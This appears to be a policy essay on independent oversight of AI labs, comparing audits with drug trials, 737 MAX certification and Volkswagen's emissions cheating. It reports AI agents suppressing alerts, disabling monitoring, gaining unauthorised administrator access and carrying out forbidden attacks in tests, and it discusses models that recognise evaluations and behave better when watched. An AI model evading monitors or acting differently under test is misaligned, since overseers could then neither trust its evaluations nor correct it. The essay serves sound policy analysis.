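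President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers directly.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks at a company: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

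The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards and monitoring work as intended. This wording leaves companies a lot of freedom, since a company could pay an accounting firm to confirm that staff review alarms on time or let a team of hackers attack its monitor for months. The findings go to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes any problems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

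Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document allows for the possibility that its measures will become law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

The table compares the main instruments as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider examines | Who sees the findings | What can follow a bad finding |
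|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission | Compliance and systemic risks | The Commission; the company, if it faces a fine | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice (in operation) | Signatories with the most capable models | The developer | The model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour | The Commission, through the developer's report | The developer reconsiders the risk; the Commission can use its own powers |
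| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | The public and the state, with redactions | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Developers that volunteer | The developer, from organisations the state approves | Risks of an AI system or model | The state receives annual reports from the organisations | The developer decides |
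| White House Accord (signed) | Six signatories | The developer | Whether safeguards work as intended | A committee of the developer's board | The committee follows up |

### California's suit against OpenAI

An attorney general can also demand records without a law on AI audits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. On 16 November Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

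Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit's two legal claims are that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people.

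The complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face hack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

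OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The independent reports are a weaker defence than they may appear, because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded how well its safeguards had worked, which is the main issue in Bonta's case. The state can pursue that question without OpenAI's consent. In a lawsuit it can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that hides or destroys evidence. OpenAI can't limit testimony to approved staff, as it does with Apollo, or end the state's case by declining to invite it back, as it could with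 an outside assessor.

A judge can also order OpenAI to change its practices. Bonta wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget, and to give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. The state could argue for a much higher count, such as by counting every user OpenAI misled, but the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

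Legal compulsion also has limits. Six weeks after the subpoena, Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. A case can take years, and a judge may keep trade secrets out of the public record. The state's lawyers will also need technical experts, probably from the same small group that the labs invite.

The suit may also make developers less willing to cooperate. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and after the next incident a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to disclose less and to keep METR out. A legal duty to report would partly solve this. Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but it defines the term narrowly. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that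 showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Should outside assessment be mandatory?

The main argument for requiring outside assessment by law is that developers can refuse a voluntary assessment or limit it, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio only four days with Astra. An evaluator who objects can complain publicly but can't force the developer to give more access. Under the EU's rules, a company that refuses access risks a fine.

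A common rule would also prevent developers from gaining an advantage by avoiding scrutiny. Without one, a lab that invites strict evaluators may have to delay a release while a competitor that invites none can go ahead. Pusateri's complaint that California singled out OpenAI is, perhaps unintentionally, a good argument for rules that apply to every large developer.

Critics can reply that nobody can yet test a model well enough to certify that it is safe. The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but that phrase comes from financial auditing, which has had decades to agree on its standards. AI evaluators have little beyond the voluntary AEF-1. If legislators wrote today's testing methods into law, developers might keep using them long after better ones existed.

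The Illinois law mostly avoids this danger because it requires an audit without prescribing the tests. The auditor's task is also easier, since checking whether a company did what it promised doesn't require knowing how to measure every danger in a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But this kind of audit reveals little about the model itself, and a company could pass it and still release a model with dangers that its framework didn't cover.

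There are also few qualified auditors. MultiState points out that the delay until 2028 gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The workload may be manageable, since so few companies are large enough to need an audit. Five audits as long as METR's stay at Anthropic would take about 700 person-days, or the working year of three or four people. Cost shouldn't be prohibitive either. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, highlights the $400,000 in computing credits for the investigation at OpenAI. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. It is harder to find people who understand these systems and have no stake in the companies that build them.

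The most serious objection is that audits may become box-ticking. A developer can write an undemanding framework and hire an auditor who only checks that the paperwork exists. The law's ban on payment by results won't prevent this by itself, because an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. But Illinois requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and the public will be able to compare reports from different auditors. This should make very superficial work easier to spot, although redactions could hide some of it.

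The EU has less of this problem because the Commission chooses the experts, but its evaluations are occasional, while Illinois's audits are annual. A stronger law would require a yearly audit by an auditor appointed by a public body. Voluntary pilots would still be useful for training auditors and trying out methods before legislators require them.

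## Drug trials, where the company runs the test and others check the data

A drug company, like an AI developer, usually tests its own product and profits if the test goes well. The public can still have some trust in drug trials because outsiders approve the plan, watch the results as they accumulate and recalculate them afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then refuse to let the company sell the drug. The EU and Illinois each have some, but not all, of these checks for AI.

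### One trial from protocol to approval

Suppose a company has a drug meant to prevent second heart attacks. After smaller studies, it plans a trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug and 3,000 take a placebo for three years. The steps in this invented example are typical of a large American trial.

Before the first patient enrols, the company writes a protocol. It names the main outcome, such as the share of patients who have another heart attack or die, and explains how the company will analyse the data. According to Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, the company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and later report the results that its original methods produce. If the drug fails to prevent heart attacks but happens to reduce chest pain, the company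 can't tell the FDA that chest pain was the main outcome.

An ethics board then decides whether the risks to patients are acceptable and whether patients will understand them. The trial can't start without the board's approval, so this step works as a hold point.

During the trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so a doctor who hopes it works can't interpret an ambiguous scan more favourably for the patients on it. The main job of the data monitoring committee, also called a safety board, is to notice if the drug is killing people. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance document, explains that the committee is often the only group that can compare the two sets of patients before the trial ends.

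The company sets up the committee and pays its members, who should otherwise have no continuing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors. That rule is stricter than AEF-1 on ties to competitors. A similar rule for AI would probably keep Goodfire off a committee overseeing a trial at OpenAI if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire.

A written charter sets out in advance what the committee will see and when. The committee can recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial, but the company decides. The committee usually needs less evidence to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit. Each extra look at the data is another chance for a useless drug to seem effective by luck, so the plan must set how strong the evidence of benefit has to be to end the trial early.

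After the trial, the company gives the FDA its raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. The FDA can also inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. For example, an inspector can visit a hospital that took part and compare patients' medical records with what the company reported.

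| Step | Task it bears on | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the protocol and main outcome | Setting the claim and pass mark | The company, with FDA review |
| Ethical approval | Running the test | An ethics board |
| Blinding | Running and scoring the test | The company and the trial's doctors |
| Interim review | Scoring, and acting on early signs of harm | The data monitoring committee |
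| Reanalysis of patient data | Scoring | FDA statisticians |
| Site inspections | Running the test | FDA inspectors |
| Publication | Publishing the result | The company, its researchers and the FDA |
| Approval or refusal | Acting on the result | The FDA |

An AI lab could copy the data monitoring committee fairly easily. In the four-week trial of a monitor, an outside group could keep the running count of catches and misses to itself, so that the security team couldn't adjust the monitor halfway through to improve a poor score. The FDA warns that a committee may be impractical in a short trial, but suggests planned pauses, for instance before patients receive a higher dose. A lab could likewise pause before giving its agents wider permissions.

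### What the FDA knew and what doctors could read

Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, and searched for matching medical journal articles to compare them with. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
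|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA counted 38 of the 74 trials as positive, or 51%. A doctor who read every published article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%.

Most of the difference comes from the 23 unpublished trials, but the 11 in the first column are more relevant to a witness. All 11 failed on the main outcome named in their protocols, but the articles presented a positive result. Nine articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a secondary outcome that looked better. The companies had set a pass mark in advance, but that didn't help readers who had no access to it.

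The missing and altered results gave doctors reason to think the drugs were about a third more effective than they were. The drugs did better than placebo by an average of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies and researchers had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them.

An article can report its results accurately and still have a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 depression trials, including 15 negative ones that journals published as negative. For five of these 15, the abstract still concluded that the treatment worked. Someone who read OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra but not its system card would have been similarly misinformed about the model's simulated supply-chain attacks.

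The FDA had the full data throughout, so its checks did much more to protect its own decisions than to inform doctors. The White House Accord has a similar weakness because it promises an outside evaluator's findings only to the company's board committee.

### Heart attacks in the Vioxx trials

Merck's painkiller Vioxx had safety problems even though the FDA had approved it and a safety board oversaw its largest early trial. Merck began that trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 with more than 8,000 patients, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. But 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000.

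The safety board was poorly equipped to deal with this. It had no cardiologist, and the trial had no standard procedure for recording heart problems. The chairman and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post, though he later wrote that he had always exercised independent medical judgement. Shortly before the trial ended, the board recommended that Merck include data on serious heart problems. Merck stopped counting these a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. The FDA received the later cases, but the journal article left them out. The journal's editors afterwards called the article's conclusions about safety misleading.

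VIGOR also had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. The second explanation prevailed at first, although there was little evidence for it. Vioxx's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes only in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. So even an outsider with honest data can accept a convenient explanation, especially if nobody insisted on the right comparison beforehand.

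Merck was also accused of withholding mortality data from the FDA in 2001 and running one trial with no outside safety board, according to PBS NewsHour's *Merck Faces New Questions Over Vioxx Risks Research*. Merck's denials were more general. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter from the company about an article on drug advertising, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had developed or marketed the drug improperly "simply false".

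Another trial's safety board eventually settled the matter. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo to see whether the drug prevented colon polyps, and the board recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*).

By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that number by the polyp trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to estimate a potential 1.3 million extra cases. This is probably too high, since the trial tested long-term use and many people take a painkiller only briefly, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 cases.

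Nissen mainly discusses a different trial, which ended early after the news about Vioxx and similar drugs. Nobody could reliably interpret the resulting data, which he blames on a failure to follow rigorous stopping procedures. Anyone who gives a witness the power to halt an AI trial should therefore agree in advance on what would justify halting it.

Disclosure rules became stricter soon after the withdrawal. New requirements to register trials came in 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Articles now agreed with the FDA on 47% of the trials without a positive result, up from 11%, and they exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as before.

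That is clear progress, though the newer group had only 15 negative trials and other things may have changed too. Eight of the 15 still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form. Five of those eight tested one drug, vilazodone, and Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) finds that AI often lacks the features that make drug approval workable. A drug is an identifiable molecule that stays the same from the first patient to the last. A developer can change a model every week through further training or new surrounding software, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in two rounds, a month apart, and got different results for a model with the same name.

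A lab could freeze one version for a four-week trial, but the result might soon be out of date, and a longer trial would make this worse. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, points out that clinical trials for one drug can take as long as a decade in total. It may be more useful to test a procedure that outlasts any one model, such as how the lab checks its monitor after each update.

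Drug trials also measure harms that doctors already understand. Doctors know, for instance, that many drugs can damage the liver, and they have good ways to detect the damage and estimate its likelihood. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the serious harms an AI model might cause, let alone assign probabilities to them.

The monitor trial is closer to a drug trial because it has a definite outcome, the share of planted actions that the monitor catches. But its 200 planted actions resemble real misbehaviour only if their designers guessed well, whereas patients in a heart trial resemble the people who will later take the drug. Blinding is also harder, because an AI agent, unlike a drug, might recognise the trial and behave better until it is over.

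The most troublesome difference for a witness is that an AI lab can easily hide a test. A drug trial involves hospitals, doctors, an ethics board and often thousands of patients, so the company can hardly keep it secret. An AI lab can run a test ten times overnight and show outsiders only the best run.

Registration would help with this, and researchers have begun to adapt it to AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals encourage or require it, and that reviewers ask how many configurations of a system the researchers tried. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the bias that Turner and colleagues found, giving the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one that worked. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a draft protocol for registering AI evaluations.

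But a lab could rehearse its test privately and register the test only once it knew the monitor would pass. Drug companies rarely have this option with a large trial, because a rehearsal would need thousands more patients. An AI lab's rehearsal may need only some computing time. Registration would be more useful if an outsider supplied new test cases after the lab had registered its plan and frozen the monitor.

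The other large difference is that the drug regulator can keep a product off the market. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA can set detailed rules for trials largely because a company needs its approval to sell a drug. Companies also want to stay on good terms with the agency because they will need approval for their next drug. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds no similar motivation in AI, where rich companies can often treat fines as a budget item.

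Companies' record after approval, when the FDA has less to withhold, supports this argument. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a similar approval stage for the most capable AI models, with compulsory outside audits. It would also make the industry pay fees towards oversight, so that regulators and evaluators could stay independent. It acknowledges that compliance costs could favour the largest companies, and that a regulator may depend on industry experts for its knowledge.

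A veto also needs a published pass mark, so that a developer knows what its model has to achieve, as a drug company knows which outcome its trial has to meet. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House had in effect created an "FDA for AI" without a pass mark. Export controls had kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato opposes this kind of vetting, but it had a fair complaint that nobody knew what would make the models safe enough to release.

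## Aircraft and car approval in the cases of the 737 MAX and Volkswagen

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes detailed standards, so aircraft makers know in advance what a new design has to achieve. Airlines can't carry passengers in an aircraft until the agency has approved its design. The FAA still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. American car regulators had similar powers, and for years they approved Volkswagen diesels that polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Both products passed official tests whose conditions differed from ordinary use in important ways.

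### How the FAA approves a design

A manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply to a new aircraft. It then writes certification plans that explain how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.

This process includes official test witnessing. Before a test that counts towards approval, the FAA or its delegate approves the test plan, and an inspector confirms that the part or aircraft matches its drawings. During the test, a witness checks whether the manufacturer's team follows the plan and records the results correctly. For flight tests, the manufacturer's pilots fly first and report their results, and then FAA pilots fly the aircraft themselves. AI labs could usefully copy the inspector's check by having someone confirm, in the trial of an internal monitor, that the version under test is the one the lab uses.

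The inspector or witness may be an employee of the manufacturer, because American law lets the FAA delegate much of this work. Boeing has a unit of about 1,500 people who do this work under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. They can approve documents and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets a rule. Boeing pays them, so they have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

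After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) describes delegation as common around the world and useful, because it gives regulators access to expertise they lack. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 45 people, including 24 engineers, some with little experience. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

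The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and delegated more as the project went on. The work it delegated later included safety documents on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in both crashes.

### How MCAS changed during approval

Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on an existing aircraft and had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

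Boeing originally intended MCAS only for certain high-speed turns. During flight testing, it extended the software to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the changes, which included a large increase in how far MCAS could push the nose down, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

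Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight test staff had learned of the change, but the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not. A witness to an AI trial may likewise see something important and still make no difference if the person who decides on the release never hears about it.

The paperwork made the change hard to notice. Boeing wrote many of the documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover low speeds. The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

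Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, a new flight-control function. The company had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and MCAS could have endangered that promise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. They consulted a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA's interests, who agreed to the plan.

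Boeing replied that it had never hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA and customers about it, using its name and describing it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information, and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the minutes are Boeing's own, and the international team independently concluded that the FAA's technical staff lacked key details of how MCAS worked.

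### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots to correct a false activation quickly. The software moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds. The stabiliser would by then have moved just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome, but it would move twice as far if the pilot took eight seconds.

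The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies that supported these numbers. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. The team also noted that a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one.

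Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing mentioned this result repeatedly in internal documents but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. A witness who attended only the official tests wouldn't have learned of it either.

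The problem recurred after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether to return the MAX to service. The Senate Commerce Committee investigated an official simulator test in which two FAA pilots had to respond to an MCAS failure. According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials told the pilots just before the test to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the switch that counteracts MCAS. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, the time Boeing had assumed, and the other took about 16 seconds despite the reminder.

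| Who responded | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in Boeing's safety analysis | Assumed | 4 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot, 2012 | Simulator, false MCAS activation | More than 10 seconds |
| First FAA pilot | Official simulator test, after Boeing's reminder | About 4 seconds |
| Second FAA pilot | The same test | About 16 seconds |
| Three airline crews | A whistleblower's informal test in a simulator of the older 737, without MCAS | 7, 9 and 11 seconds |

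The Senate investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly coached the pilots and that FAA officials had gone along with it. Their evidence is fairly thin, consisting of the whistleblower's account and an interview with an FAA employee who confirmed it. Their report is inconsistent about when the test took place, and the Transportation Department's lawyers stopped another employee, apparently the slower pilot, from answering questions about it. But if the account is right, the coaching happened even though FAA staff attended the test in person. A witness to an AI safety test should therefore watch the briefing as well as the test itself, and record any hints the lab's team gives to people or models.

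### Two crashes and the official findings

MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could therefore falsely indicate to the software that the nose was too high.

Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", so it had to show that the probability was no more than one in ten million. It met this limit partly by assuming a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team considered this a non-standard use of FAA guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

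On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots countered it until they lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The Lion Air pilots' manual did not describe MCAS because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave the system out, and the FAA had agreed.

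*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A witness could have truthfully reported that both had followed the process even while the FAA lacked that understanding.

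It is hard to know whether closer involvement would have prevented the crashes. The international team believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer. The team made this judgement with hindsight, but it is plausible, because an engineer who knew that MCAS depended on one sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down would have had good reason to object.

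### Has delegation improved?

Members of Boeing's delegated unit had trouble raising concerns with the FAA. They were expected to try to resolve problems inside the unit first, and could contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical questions. They then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team also found signs of "undue pressure" on unit members. OpenAI's limits on which employees may speak to Apollo create a similar problem.

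Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, gives the FAA a say in who joins a delegated unit, and bars managers from interfering with the unit's work. It also limits the FAA's power to delegate decisions about new critical features until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. These provisions address the MCAS failures quite directly.

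The results are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect members' pay and furlough ranking. In 2019, the FAA had taken away Boeing's authority to issue final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It restored part of that authority in September 2025, which suggests some renewed confidence in Boeing's production but reveals little about how well the FAA now checks new designs.

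The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft so that it properly covers new technology. Under the other, the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft would, among other things, document the parameters, procedures and outcomes of its flight tests. This is basic record-keeping for anyone who witnesses a test, and an AI evaluator could adopt it at once.

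### Volkswagen's test mode

The MAX did badly in service partly because test pilots knew what was coming. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the test itself.

American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, with the driving wheels turning on rollers. The driver followed a published sequence of speeds, which made results from different cars comparable but also made the test easy for software to detect. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. When these matched the laboratory procedure, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it made them less effective, and the car released far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

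Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to measure how diesel cars performed on American roads. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and published their results in May 2014.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
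| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

The two Volkswagens met the emissions limit when a Californian government laboratory ran the standard test on them. A witness there could have confirmed every reading without learning what the cars emitted on the road. To find that out, the researchers had to measure the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test, but they did not need better instruments than the laboratory had.

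Differences of 15 or 35 times are too large for traffic, hills and weather to explain easily, and the BMW showed that a diesel could do much better on similar roads. Three cars can't represent a whole fleet, and the study couldn't show what had caused the excess, but it gave regulators a good reason to investigate.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update that did not fix the excess emissions. Outsiders had supplied the evidence, but the company did not admit the deception until September 2015, after regulators had used their power to refuse approval of its diesels for the next model year. Around 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

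The researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, since anyone could rent or borrow one. AI evaluators often lack this advantage. Outsiders can buy access to a released AI model and test it the same way, but they can access an unreleased model used inside a lab only on the lab's terms.

### AI models that recognise a test

AI evaluators often compare a model that behaves well only under test to a Volkswagen diesel. In both cases, a good test score may reveal little about behaviour in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Its test results may therefore mislead the developer as well as the witness.

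In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

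That experiment asked the models directly, so it measured whether they could recognise a test, not how often they thought about it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, gives a figure closer to the latter. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. The true share may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

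Neither figure shows how much the models' behaviour changed as a result, and both describe models that are now old. GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that AISI's test was a simulation, yet it still carried out forbidden attacks, so a model that notices a test may not always behave well. Such awareness makes a reassuring result much harder to trust, and it also makes an alarming one harder to interpret.

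Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those. In 200 announced tests, a witness would see it break the rule four times on average, or 2%, compared with 20 times in 200 real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2%.

### Unannounced tests, real records and model internals

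Car regulators responded to the Volkswagen case by making tests less predictable. The EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add tests designed to find software like Volkswagen's, and the European Union began requiring road tests with portable equipment in 2017. An AI lab could similarly let an outsider plant opportunities for forbidden behavior among an agent's ordinary tasks, on dates the lab's staff don't know.

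Keeping the date secret stops the staff from preparing, but it does not hide the test from the model. A file named "passwords", for example, may look staged. Evaluators can make the test more realistic, such as by changing one detail of a real task from the lab's records. Realism also brings risks, especially if the agent can reach real systems, as AISI's agents did in July 2026.

Another remedy is to examine records of real use, which contain no test for the model to detect. This is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. It works best for frequent behaviour, since a dangerous action that occurs once in a million tasks will probably be missing from any sample an outsider can read. The lab may also have to withhold customers' data, and a model may behave better if it predicts that someone will read its logs.

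Records can also omit the most important fact. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same MCAS failure on its previous flight, and the crew survived because a third pilot in the cockpit realised they should use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next crew never learned that they had been used. A witness who reads an AI lab's incident log should therefore compare it with the original transcripts and ask the staff what they did to fix each problem.

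Researchers can also look for patterns of activity inside the model that appear when it processes a test, suppress those patterns, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. The method can give some idea of how much a good score depends on the model recognising the test.

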